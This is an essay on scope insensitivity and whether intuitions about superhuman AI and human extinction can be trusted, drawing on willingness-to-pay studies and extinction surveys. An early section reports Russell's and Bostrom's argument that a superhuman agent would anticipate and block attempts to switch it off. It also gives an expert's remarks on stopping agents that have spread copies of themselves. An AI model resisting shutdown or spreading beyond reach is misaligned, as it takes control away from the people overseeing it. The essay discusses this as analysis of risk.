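# Scope insensitivity and the reliability of intuitions about superhuman agents and astronomical stakes

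## What scope insensitivity is and which judgements it affects

Scope insensitivity, also called scope neglect, is the tendency for people's responses to a problem to change too little when its size changes. For example, someone might give fifty pounds to protect one village from flooding but only fifty-five to protect a hundred. Scope means the size of whatever a person is judging, such as the number of lives, years, copies of a computer program or steps in a plan. Psychologists and economists have studied the effect mainly by asking people what they would pay to protect wildlife or save lives. It is also relevant to thinking about advanced artificial intelligence and the long-term future, because human intuitions formed in response to opponents of human speed and skill, and to harms that affected a few people at a time.

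An intuition is a judgement that seems true to someone who has not reached it by conscious reasoning. Two examples show where size might mislead intuition. Example 1 is the forecast that people could always stop a misbehaving AI, because there are billions of us and we could switch it off. Example 2 is the value judgement that losing all future generations would be only somewhat worse than losing most people now alive. Both bear on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, but at different points in the argument.

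Example 1 affects how dangerous a failure of alignment would be. If people can always switch the system off, they can find and repair the faults in a badly aligned AI, and a theory of alignment doesn't have to be right the first time. If they can't, the theory has to be right before anyone runs the system. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the off switch perhaps the most common reply that AI researchers give to worries about superintelligence. He answers that such a machine would foresee the attempt and prevent it in order to achieve its goal, not because it wished to stay alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point in a talk covered by IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom*. He said that chimpanzees had reasons to switch humanity off but never did, because people anticipate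 threats and plan around them. Both men are describing a superhuman agent, meaning a system that pursues goals and outperforms the best people at the tasks that matter for reaching them.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. About 35% agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a five-point scale of agreement, academics averaged 2.93, people in industry 2.71 and AI safety researchers 1.29. Respondents who wanted AI better than the best human scientists to arrive soon averaged 3.4, while those who would never build it averaged 1.8. Those who agreed more strongly also tended to believe that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The averages are rough, because only a tenth of the people Field emailed took part and at most about ten were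 safety researchers, largely from Field's own fellowship programme. The correlations also don't show whether experts dismiss alignment worries because they think the off switch is dependable, or think it is dependable because the worries already seem silly to them.

Example 2 affects how much weight to give a chance of disaster. Someone who accepts it can believe that a misaligned AI might kill everyone and still rank that outcome near the worst imaginable war or pandemic. Those who reject it may think that extinction involves astronomical stakes, meaning outcomes that affect many orders of magnitude more lives than exist today. Even a small reduction in the chance of extinction could then justify large sacrifices now, including a slower arrival of useful AI. Accepting Example 2 removes the extra weight that the future would add, but alignment would still matter because billions of people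 are alive now.

Example 1 leaves out the scale of the AI's advantage, and Example 2 leaves out the size of the future. Example 1 gives a large number only for the human side of the contest, so it would read the same if the AI ran a thousand times faster or in a million copies. Example 2 reads the same whether the future would have held ten more generations or ten million.

### Forecasts and valuations

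Scope insensitivity is defined using the words "too little", which need a standard to be measured against, and the two examples have no common standard. Example 1 is a predictive intuition, which is about what will happen or what an agent can do. Events can prove it right or wrong, and people can ask how often similar judgements have come true. Example 2 is an evaluative intuition, which is about how good, bad, right or wrong something is. No later event will show whether losing the future was twice as bad as losing most of the present population or a million times as bad, and philosophers dispute whether such a judgement needs a track record.

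*When do intuitions need to be reliable?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that intuitions often don't need to be reliable. A chess player's feeling that White is winning is a prediction, so it deserves weight if the player is a grandmaster who has learned from years of wins and losses, and little if the player is a beginner. But someone who finds a moral or logical principle compelling may only be expressing how strongly it appeals to them, without predicting anything, and asking how "reliable" that is would be a "category error". The essay applies this to the repugnant conclusion, the claim that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. It argues that it would be odd to dismiss someone's dislike of that conclusion merely because nobody gets feedback about the value of abstract populations. Anyone who holds Example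 2 could defend it in the same way.

How far the protection extends depends partly on what morality is. Moral realists think that moral truths hold whatever anyone feels about them, so they treat an intuition as evidence of such a truth. According to a footnote in the essay, the expression and the prediction are supposed to be the same for realists, which means the question of reliability still applies to their intuitions.

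It also depends on what the speaker means. Example 2 could be a guess about what the speaker would believe after some years of thought, which could be wrong. It could be a basic commitment that needs no support if it is consistent with the speaker's other principles. Or the speaker may expect to keep it after using reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting particular judgements and general principles to one another until they fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a permissive version of that method, in which intuitions are "simply opinions" and any of them may be included.

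Even under the permissive version, a person who holds the judgement in Example 2 and also believes that each additional good life makes the world better by the same amount has to explain why billions upon billions of lives add so little. The conflict is between the person's own views, so no track record is needed to show it. There may be a principled answer, for instance that people who never come to exist lose nothing. In that case the weak response to size is a considered position, and calling it insensitivity would assume the point in dispute. Example 2 also relies on predictions about how many generations there would be and how well they would live, which can be checked against what happens.

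Other philosophers want intuitions to be checked against something independent, as well as being consistent. Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, traces this demand to a 1998 paper by Robert Cummins. Galileo's critics could fairly ask whether the mountains he saw on the Moon were artefacts of his telescope, and he could answer by pointing it at objects of known size and distance. Cummins argued that philosophical intuitions can't be checked this way. The check would require independent access to the truth, presumably through a finished theory, and anyone who had such a theory would no longer need the intuitions.

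Irikefe replies that eyesight would fail this test too. An ophthalmologist checks a patient's vision using her own, which someone else must check, and the chain ends with someone whose eyes nobody has checked. He defends a looser standard called extrapolative calibration and thinks that philosophical intuitions can already meet it, but Jonathan Weinberg and his colleagues, who proposed the standard, doubt that philosophers yet have a fruitful way to apply it. Irikefe's reply succeeds against Cummins's version of the demand. It is a weaker defence of intuitions about enormous populations, which the philosopher John Broome thinks nobody has reason to trust.

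### When intuitive skill deserves trust

Researchers understand predictive intuitions better. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions work. In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory. For example, an experienced nurse can sense that a newborn has an infection before the blood test shows it.

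This kind of recognition requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues and a proper chance to learn them, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Without that regularity, people learn nothing from experience, and Kahneman and Klein rate the validity of long-term political forecasts and predictions of individual share prices as close to zero. A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is skilled, because nothing about how an intuition feels shows whether it comes from skill.

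Part of Example 1 passes this test easily, because operators stop programs every day and find out at once whether they succeeded. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, an explainer from September 2026, the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot says that whoever deployed an AI agent can halt it by denying it computing power. He adds that if a program has spread copies of itself as a computer worm does, people would have to interrupt all the copies simultaneously, device by device. As businesses and public institutions come to depend on AI, cutting off its computing power will also stop work they rely on.

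A superhuman agent that expects the attempt is even further from what people have experience with. Kahneman and Klein class warfare with poker as an environment where people can develop skill despite uncertainty, so there is no reason to think that contests between opponents are unlearnable in general. But commanders learned by fighting human enemies. Nobody has had long practice against an opponent that outperforms the best people at everything that decides the outcome. Without that practice, the condition about learning is not met, however regular such contests might be.

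Someone who knows how to shut down a server may feel just as sure about shutting down a superhuman agent. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise, in which a professional has real skill at one task, and both the professional and onlookers mistake it for skill at a neighbouring one. For example, a financial analyst may be good at judging a firm's commercial prospects but unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced.

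Feedback can also be prompt but misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so made his hunches come true by infecting them. A long run of easy shutdowns is far less perverse, but it is still biased because the systems that were shut down were weaker than the one in question. Example 1 could still be true, but its defenders would need to argue for it from facts about power supplies, copies and dependence, since their confidence is not evidence.

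Similar conditions apply to moral intuitions. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, argues that a good moral intuition needs good data, meaning a representative set of cases to learn from, and a good trainer, meaning feedback in line with people's ultimate values. Which cases are representative depends on how the intuition will be used. Learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone to fish in the Mediterranean, but it won't prepare them for ice fishing in Manitoba. Greene was responding to the philosopher Peter Railton, who sees intuitions as products of flexible, sophisticated learning and thinks critics underrate them. Greene agrees that the learning is sophisticated but argues that even the best learning process produces bad intuitions about cases unlike those it learned from.

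By this standard, the data for Example 2 are poor, because no one has learned from a case of human extinction. The trainer is harder to assess. Daily life rewards concern for people nearby, and much of the dispute over Example 2 is about whether that reward matches the values people hold on reflection.

The argument depends heavily on what counts as unfamiliar. Greene had earlier advised people to trust conscious reasoning over emotional reactions when a problem is unfamiliar, and Dale, in *Neurons and normativity*, asks what exactly an unfamiliar problem is. The question is a fair one, because unless people know how an intuition arose, they cannot easily tell which experience it depended on or which new problems it can handle. Extinction as a whole is surely new, but a judgement about it may draw on familiar events, namely the death of a child and the end of a family line.

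### How the idea entered discussion of AI and extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 paper *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* brought findings of this kind to readers concerned with human extinction. Yudkowsky writes on the dangers of AI, but here he was reviewing other people's experiments for a collection on global catastrophes, and most of what he reported had nothing to do with machines.

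Yudkowsky's material on floods is closest to Example 1. He discusses it under availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. He quotes a 1962 study by Kates of people living on flood plains, who seemed not to worry about losses larger than those from recent floods. He also cites later work finding that dams and levees made floods rarer but people less careful, so average yearly damage rose. Yudkowsky infers that people assume nothing worse can happen than the small hazards they have lived through, and that they may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. The extension from floods to extinction is his own, and he makes it tentatively. If he is right, a history of AI failures that people survived and brought under control would encourage the same mistake.

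The chapter's section on scope neglect opens with the survey in which people offered nearly the same sum to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. Yudkowsky reports that, according to the most widely accepted explanation, people respond to a mental picture of one typical victim, which stays the same however many victims there are. He quotes the physiologist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said he would risk his life for one suffering man but was "unable to multiply one man's suffering by a 100 million".

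Yudkowsky made a bolder claim about extinction. The largest catastrophes in written history killed tens of millions of people, and he thought that at 500 million deaths, and especially at the death of everyone, people switch to "a different mode of thinking". He wrote that people who would never hurt a child say that perhaps the species does not deserve to survive, and that those who would take offence at a proposal to destroy Paris discuss the end of humanity calmly, as if it belonged to myth or novels.

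This hypothesis makes a different prediction from scope insensitivity. If people's response to size only flattens out, extinction should feel about as bad as a somewhat smaller disaster, but if they switch to a different mode of thinking, it could feel less bad. Yudkowsky called the claim "only an anecdotal observation" and noted that there was not yet any experimental literature on the psychology of existential risks.

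He also worried that readers of a list of biases might look for them only in their opponents, and so become slower to change their own minds. He advised starting with an opponent's factual errors and, if there were none, asking why the psychology should matter. This advice works for Example 1, because whether people could cut the power is a factual question. It helps less with Example 2, because two people can agree on every forecast about the future and still disagree about how bad it would be to lose it.

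## Testing whether a judgement responds to size

People who disagree about how bad extinction would be can still test whether their judgements about it respond to size. A researcher changes only the number in a question, gives the versions to separate groups or to the same people, and compares the change in their answers with a standard. The researcher has to set the standard before seeing the answers, because almost any pattern can seem reasonable afterwards.

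To test Example 2, a researcher could ask one group how much worse it would be to lose ten future generations than to lose most people now alive, and ask another group about ten million generations. If both groups said "somewhat worse", the number would have made no difference. Most of the evidence, though, is about smaller stakes and comes from contingent valuation, in which economists ask people what they would pay for something nobody sells, such as cleaner lakes.

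### Birds, lakes and wilderness areas

William Desvousges and his colleagues conducted the bird survey that Yudkowsky described by giving questionnaires to shoppers in Atlanta malls. One group read about saving 2,000 birds from dying in oil ponds, a second about saving 20,000 and a third about saving 200,000. The groups offered to pay an average of $80, $78 and $88, respectively. Carson (1997) reports in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* that the median offer was $25 in all three groups.

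Carson, an economist who designs such surveys, thinks a quick questionnaire in a mall is a poor way to learn what people value. The wording may also have blurred the difference between the three numbers. It described them as much less than 1% of the bird population, less than 1%, and about 2%, so a shopper who paid attention to the percentages would have read about a tiny share each time. A few very large offers also distorted the averages. With those trimmed, Carson found that people offered somewhat more as the share of birds rose, but he accepts that the survey should probably count as evidence of insensitivity.

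David Schkade and John Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people, who talked through their reasoning. The average offers in the three groups were $84, $62 and $122. Carson then dropped the two people who had offered $1,000 or more, and the averages became $54, $62 and $88, a steady rise. Two answers were enough to hide this rise because each group had only about 30 people.

Daniel Kahneman had started the argument at a workshop in 1984 by claiming that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more tax to protect fish in all the lakes of Ontario than to protect those in Muskoka, a small part of the province. Other researchers cited the finding widely, but Carson points out that Kahneman never published a statistical test of it. When Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's own graph, the difference was about 50%.

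Findings about wilderness areas also differ widely. Yudkowsky's essay *Scope Insensitivity* cites a finding from four states in the western US, where people offered 28% more for all 57 wilderness areas than for a single one. But Carson reports a survey by Peter Diamond and colleagues in which people offered an average of $28.54 for a single area, Selway-Bitterroot, and $78.90 for all 57, nearly three times as much. Both results come from the same collection of research, which the oil company Exxon sponsored.

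### Separate groups or the same person

People who see both numbers nearly always offer more for the larger one. Groups that each see only one number show this difference less reliably. Someone asked only about 20,000 birds has to decide whether that is a lot without anything to compare it with. If the same person is then asked about 200,000, they can see that the number has changed, and they may feel foolish offering the same amount again.

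When separate groups each judge one option, they can even put the highest value on the smallest. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, business students about to travel to Bangkok said what they would pay for insurance against terrorism. On average, those offered cover for only the flight home would pay $17.19, those offered cover for both flights $13.90, and those offered cover for the whole trip $7.44. Presumably no student who saw all three policies would have paid the most for the least cover.

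Critics of contingent valuation give little weight to tests that ask the same person to value different amounts, because they suspect that respondents know more should cost more and raise their offers without thinking about the amounts. Carson replies with a study of Mono Lake in California, where respondents valued three successive rises in the water level. They valued the second rise more than the first, but the third much less than either, because it would topple many of the lake's famous rock towers. They had considered the water's effects as well as its amount.

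People who hear an argument about the far future usually hear one number or none, so asking separate groups about different numbers gives a better picture of the intuitions they bring to it. Asking the same person about both numbers shows what they think after comparing them, which may be closer to a view they would defend. However, using separate groups requires many more participants to detect the effect of the number, because people differ widely in how much they offer for the same thing.

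### Measuring the response

Scope elasticity puts different experiments on one scale. It is the percentage change in a valuation for a one per cent change in size. For two sizes N₁ and N₂, with valuations V₁ and V₂, the formula is

elasticity = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(N₂/N₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A value of 1 means that the valuation grows in proportion to size, and 0 means that it doesn't change. For the birds in the mall survey, ln(88/80)/ln(100) is about 0.02. At that rate, doubling the number of birds would raise the average offer by about 1.4%.

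| What people valued | Increase in size | Change in offer | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, mall survey (average) | 100 times | $80 to $88 | 0.02 |
| Birds, think-aloud survey (median) | 100 times | $25 to $50 | 0.15 |
| Wilderness areas, in *Scope Insensitivity* | 57 times | 28% more | 0.06 |
| Wilderness areas, in Carson | 57 times | $28.54 to $78.90 | 0.25 |
| Lower risk of death from drinking water | about 600 times | $3.78 to $15.23 | 0.22 |

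The drinking-water figures, from *Scope Insensitivity*, show that the weak response isn't confined to wildlife. The essay also mentions an experiment in which Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene varied the number of lives saved by a factor of ten and found no effect.

An elasticity also depends on how size is measured. Selway-Bitterroot contains roughly a tenth of the land in the 57 areas, so the larger offer covered about ten times as much wilderness when measured in acres. The same answers then give an elasticity of 0.44 instead of 0.25. The table gives no elasticity for the Ontario lakes because the 50% difference is hard to interpret without first deciding whether to count lakes, fish or square miles.

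### Lives saved and lives at risk

A different kind of test keeps the number of lives saved the same and changes how many people are in danger. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) argued that "a life is a life", so an ideal judgement would not respond to the size of the surrounding disaster.

In their first study, 54 students compared aid programmes in pairs. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. In the pairs, students compared each of these with a jobs or transport programme, not with each other, and they favoured the small-camp programme more. Asked directly at the end, 44% said it was better to save lives in the small camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the large one. A lower risk of riots over scarce water or of reinfection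 could be a sensible reason to prefer the small camp, but only one student mentioned riots and seven mentioned infection, some of them as a reason to help the large camp.

In the second study, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a water-purifying plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. Their average rating was 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They would have sent the plane in 93% of the small-camp cases and 59% of the large-camp cases. These averages exclude the students who wrongly believed the plane would save more lives in a small camp.

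Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated both studies with 4,799 people in Britain and the United States. The second study replicated twice. The first gave the opposite result all three times they ran it, with people preferring to save a smaller proportion of those at risk. One possible reason for the difference is that the second study showed people percentages. Its participants read that the plane would raise the share of water needs met from 5% to 50% in a small camp, or from 5% to 7% in a large one, while the figure of 1,500 lives came from the introduction. If the percentages explain the difference, people may have been rating how much of the problem the plane would solve.

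The third study in the original paper also suggests that people's judgements depend on how researchers present the numbers. Students said how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million if the disease killed 15,000, 160,000 or 290,000 people a year. About 65% set a higher minimum for the deadlier diseases, and the median answers were 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. But when the same students saw how many lives each of three treatments would save, most ranked the treatments by that number, and only about 16% ranked them by the proportion saved.

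### Why larger numbers have so little effect

Kahneman and two colleagues proposed that people respond to a picture of one typical victim, such as an exhausted bird soaked in oil. If so, offers should barely rise when the number of birds goes from 2,000 to 200,000, and a more distressing picture should raise them more than a larger number would. *Scope Insensitivity* allows that the number also arouses a little feeling, so that each tenfold increase in size adds about the same sum of money.

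Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind the refugee studies, compares the response to the way people perceive light. In some experiments, a lamp four times as bright as another looks only twice as bright. A similar rule for lives would be

V = N^a

where N is the number of lives, V is how much they seem to matter, and a is a number below 1. The exponent a is also the scope elasticity, so the rule predicts the same percentage response in every range. If a were 0.5, as in those experiments with light, cutting deaths from 2,000 to 1,000 would reduce V by about 13. Cutting them from 99,000 to 98,000 would reduce it by only about 1.6, although each saves a thousand people. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, calls this pattern incoherent.

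Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite an experiment on death tolls from wars that gave an exponent of 0.32. With that exponent, a war that killed nine times as many people would seem about twice as large. (They say three times as large, which would need an exponent of 0.5.) But when the researchers expressed the same totals as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, meaning that perceived size was almost exactly proportional to the number of deaths. If people's sense of large numbers followed one fixed curve, rewording the totals should not have changed the exponent so much.

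The rule also fails if concern falls as the number of victims grows, since N^a always rises when a is above zero. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reviews findings that concern sometimes does fall. Slovic connects these findings with psychic numbing, a term Robert Jay Lifton had used for how Hiroshima survivors stopped feeling anything in the face of overwhelming horror. In *If I Look At The Mass*, Slovic argues that people who would go to great lengths to rescue one victim often become indifferent when that person is one of many. *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity* proposes that this happens because information that arouses no feeling lacks meaning, so people don't use it in their judgements. On this view, a bare statistic about a million deaths might move people less than a few deaths they can picture.

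The psychologist Christopher Hsee has pointed out a simpler problem, that a number means little without something to compare it with. This explains why people respond more when they see two numbers, which a fixed image or a fixed curve does not explain. Christopher Olivola, in an article for the British Academy, suggests that people compare a death toll with the tolls they usually hear about. Most deadly events kill very few people, so a difference between two small tolls stands out, while two large ones both seem enormous. He predicts that a medium-sized disaster will be more shocking in Britain, which is not used to mass deaths, than in a country that is.

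People may also misjudge the numbers. On a line from a thousand to a billion, a million belongs about a thousandth of the way along. Someone who puts it near the middle is treating a billion as roughly two million, and will undervalue a billion lives even if they try to count each life equally. They would also underestimate the difference between a million copies of an AI and a billion, so the mistake would affect forecasts as well as valuations. Seeing the numbers drawn to scale should reduce this mistake, but it wouldn't help much if the problem is a lack of feeling.

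### How much response is enough

The dispute among economists grew heated because money depended on it. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989, a panel convened by the US ocean agency NOAA considered whether contingent valuation was reliable enough to help assess environmental damage. *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) reports that the panel said it would judge a survey unreliable if it showed "Inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult". The panel didn't say what response would be adequate.

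Carson argued that failures are rare in good surveys. He listed over 30 studies in which separate groups gave reliably different answers for different amounts, and blamed most failures on small samples, unclear descriptions or hurried interviews. Two of the studies on his list are reanalyses of Exxon's own wilderness and bird studies. His evidence refutes the claim that people always ignore size, but even a tiny response to size, such as an elasticity of 0.02, would pass his test if enough people took part.

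In *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) found that only three of the studies they reviewed gave a way to judge whether the response was large enough. Chapman and colleagues, whose study they had criticised, replied that Desvousges and colleagues had misread it. Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, agreed that the size of the response matters as well as its statistical significance. Jerry Hausman, another long-standing critic of contingent valuation, had by then called the whole method "hopeless", according to the OECD.

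Desvousges and his co-authors favoured an adding-up test. One group says what it would pay for the first part of a programme, a second says what it would pay for the remainder if it already had the first part, and a third says what it would pay for the whole. The first two amounts should add up to the third. This test allows for people wanting the second part less once they have the first, but the survey costs more. Carson also argues that such tests rest on strong assumptions about people's preferences.

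Other economists set a threshold for the elasticity. *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) reports that some researchers accept anything reliably above zero, while others have suggested 0.2 or 0.5. Lopes and Kipperberg consider 0.2 adequate.

In Lopes and Kipperberg's own survey, the verdict depends on the formula. They asked separate groups of Norwegians how much extra tax they would pay each year to prevent an oil spill in the Lofoten islands. Households would pay 1,086 kroner on average to prevent a small spill that soiled 5 kilometres of coast, and 1,869 kroner to prevent a very large one that soiled 400. Lopes and Kipperberg report an elasticity of 0.27, which passes their threshold, but the logarithmic formula gives about 0.12 for the same amounts, which fails it.

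They had used a midpoint formula, which divides each change by the average of its starting and final values. The two formulas nearly agree for small changes, but the midpoint formula gives almost the same value to all very large increases in size. An offer that doubled would score about 0.33 whether the number of lives had grown a thousandfold or a trillionfold. That makes the formula a poor choice for astronomical stakes, where the numbers may differ by many orders of magnitude.

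Lopes and Kipperberg also looked at why the response might be weak. Respondents had read that the spill was certain without new precautions, but on average they put the chance of the small spill at 54% and that of the very large one at 27%. Adjusting for these beliefs raised the elasticity from 0.27 to 0.41. A method that made fewer assumptions about how offers were distributed gave an elasticity of 0.08. The result was also weaker when the analysis included the quarter of respondents who had been excluded because of the reasons they gave for their answers.

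Such doubts could affect Example 2. A person who hears about ten million future generations may not believe there would be so many, and so may judge a much smaller loss. A researcher would need to ask people how many future generations they expected, as well as how bad it would be to lose them.

A weak response to size can also reflect what people really want. Lopes and Kipperberg suggest that many Norwegians see Lofoten as so exceptional that any serious spill would ruin it, and the number of kilometres would hardly matter. In a giant panda study they cite, people would pay 72 cents a hectare for the first five hectares of habitat but almost nothing for each extra hectare once there were 200.

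Limited budgets matter as well. One reader replied to *Scope Insensitivity* that they might pay $100 to save ten swans, but didn't have the $1 million that 100,000 would cost at the same rate. Kahneman and Jack Knetsch doubted that wealth could explain much, because people typically offer so little. Other economists reply that most of a household's money is already committed in the short run. In the Norwegian survey, better-off households were no more sensitive to the size of the spill.

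The budget defence doesn't apply to Example 2, at least when nobody mentions money, because people can call one outcome a million times worse than another whatever their budget. Rating scales create a similar problem, however. A person who gives a war that kills most of humanity nine out of ten can rate the loss of every future generation only one point higher, however much worse they think it is.

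Kahneman and Knetsch thought that people were buying moral satisfaction, the "warm glow" of having done their part. In its simplest form, this theory predicts that people will offer about the same amount for any good cause. That form is wrong, because Carson collected averages that ranged from 65 cents for a fishing plan in Florida to $5,000 for an arthritis treatment. He adds that economists shouldn't care why people would pay, as long as they really would. But the reason matters to someone who wants to know how bad an outcome is, because a donor's satisfaction could stay the same while the number of victims grew a thousandfold.

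### What a failed test shows

If two groups give the same answer for very different numbers, nobody can use their answers to compare the two cases. The average shopper offered 4 cents a bird when there were 2,000 birds and less than a twentieth of a cent when there were 200,000. Unless the additional birds mattered that much less, at least one of these prices is wrong, but the test can't show which. Shoppers may have offered too little for the large group or too much for the small one. In the same way, a failed test of Example 2 wouldn't show that extinction is worse than people think, because they might be exaggerating how bad a smaller disaster would be.

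It also wouldn't show that people are unable to do better. In the study of disease treatments, only 28% of the students had demanded the same number of lives saved whatever the death toll, but more than 60% ranked the treatments by lives saved when they could see those numbers. Because each person in a test with separate groups answers only once, we can't tell from the averages who is insensitive. Some people in a group may respond strongly while others dismiss the larger number as unbelievable.

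For Example 1, a researcher could ask separate groups how likely people would be to stop an AI that had one copy, a thousand or a million. The standard for judging their answers has to come from the facts about copying and control. The answers shouldn't change in proportion to the number of copies, because a probability can't go above 100%. The same answer for all three numbers could even be correct, for instance if a single copy could already prevent any shutdown. Someone who lowered their estimate from 99% to 98% when the number of copies rose from one to a million would have responded to the number, but they would still have to explain why a million copies were almost as easy to stop as one.

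## How people judge human extinction and very large futures

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the war that kills 99%, or between that war and the one that kills everyone. He thought the second difference was greater, because humanity could recover from the smaller war but would lose its whole future in the larger one. He predicted that most people would disagree.

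People who accept Example 2 belong to the majority Parfit expected. If losing all future generations is only somewhat worse than losing most people now alive, most of the badness has already happened by the time 99% are dead. Parfit's question also avoids the ceiling on rating scales, since people only have to judge which step is bigger.

The answers are coarse, though. If the smaller war has a badness of 1, the step to extinction is bigger only if extinction has a badness of more than 2, so a person who thinks extinction is 2.1 times as bad as the war gives the same answer as one who thinks it is a trillion times as bad.

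### What people answered

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of the question to about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because "peace" has pleasant associations, and left the type of catastrophe open. They also lowered the smaller death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery easier to believe. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. Schubert and colleagues classed those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

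Five groups each read a different version. The first group read only the outcomes. In the second group's version, the victims were zebras, whose disappearance would have little effect on people. In the third group's version, 80% or 100% of people lost the ability to have children, but nobody was killed. The fourth group read the original outcomes but was asked to remember the long-term consequences. The fifth group was told that humanity would have a very long and happy future if it survived. The table gives the share of each group that found extinction uniquely bad.

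| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare outcomes | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very long, happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

So Parfit predicted correctly, at least for people who hear the question without further information. The American study repeated the British one and found the same pattern, except that the effect of sterilisation was weaker and could have been due to chance.

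The last column comes from 71 people who named reducing existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, as their most important cause. Schubert and colleagues recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups, so many had probably met Parfit's argument before. Their answers show that the question identifies people who act on the view that extinction is uniquely bad, but not what someone who started with an open mind would conclude.

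The percentages leave out participants who ranked the outcomes in some other order, because the researchers didn't ask them the second question. That excluded 17% of the British group who read the bare outcomes and 34% of the equivalent group at Oxford. Some may have answered carelessly, while others may have thought that survivors of a catastrophe would be worse off than the dead. Counting them as people who didn't find extinction uniquely bad lowers the British figures to 19% for the bare outcomes, 39% with the reminder and 67% with the happy future, but the differences between the versions remain large.

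In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad. On a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, participants averaged 6.0 on how strongly they felt that extinction needs to be prevented, and 5.4 on whether reducing the risk deserves funding ahead of areas such as education and health care. The calm detachment that Yudkowsky described might fit some of the 22% who said extinction wasn't bad, but most people still thought the largest disaster was the worst.

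### How many lives the future might hold

How far "somewhat worse" falls short of a proportional response depends on how many lives extinction would prevent. In a 2013 paper quoted by Schubert and colleagues, Nick Bostrom gave a conservative figure of at least 10^16 lives of normal length. A steady population of a billion people, each living for a century, would reach that total in a billion years.

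Bostrom's other figures are much larger. He estimated at least 10^32 century-long lives if people settle other star systems, and 10^52 if similar lives can exist as computer simulations. The largest figure depends on having the computers and on a simulated person having a life in the relevant sense. All of these are estimates of what humanity could achieve if it survived long enough, not of how likely it is to do so.

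Even 10^16 lives is 1.25 million times today's population of 8 billion. Under the rule V = N^0.5 from the experiments on light, it would feel about 1,100 times as large (the square root of 1.25 million), which is still far more than "somewhat". Example 2 would require a much weaker response. With the elasticity of 0.02 from the mall survey of birds, 10^16 lives would feel only about 1.3 times as large as 8 billion.

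The same rule gives a prediction for the experiment, if each lost future life counts as much as a death. Let N₁ be the 6.4 billion deaths in the smaller catastrophe, and let N₂ be all the deaths in the larger one plus the future lives it prevents. A person finds extinction uniquely bad when

(N₂/N₁)^a > 2

where a is the elasticity. If the future would have held 10^16 lives, any elasticity above about 0.05 is enough. For someone who expects only ten more generations of 8 billion people, the elasticity has to be above about 0.26.

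The surveys of birds, wilderness and drinking water gave elasticities between 0.02 and 0.25. A weak response to size could therefore explain why most people chose the first 80% of deaths, if they expected a fairly short future. It is a poor explanation for anyone who expected humanity to last a billion years and had that in mind when answering.

### Why most people chose the first 80%

Answers to the bare question do not by themselves show scope insensitivity. Someone who considers only the people killed and counts every death equally will say that the first 80% of deaths are four times as bad as the last 20%. This judgment is exactly proportional to the number of deaths, although it leaves out the future.

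The group given the reminder provides the best evidence that many people had left the long-term future out. They read that humanity could recover from a catastrophe and go on to a long future, but would have no future if everyone died. The reminder gave no numbers and didn't describe the future as good. In the talk *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, Schubert (2018) said that it only highlighted inferences people could have made from the original question. Yet the share who found extinction uniquely bad roughly doubled in both countries. If people had already been thinking about future lives and had simply responded weakly to large numbers, a reminder without a number should have changed few answers.

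This can't be the whole explanation, because half of the British group and three-fifths of the American group still chose the first 80% after reading the reminder. Some who switched may also have guessed what the researchers wanted, since they were asked outright to consider the long-term consequences. Others may have doubted that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people until they read that it could.

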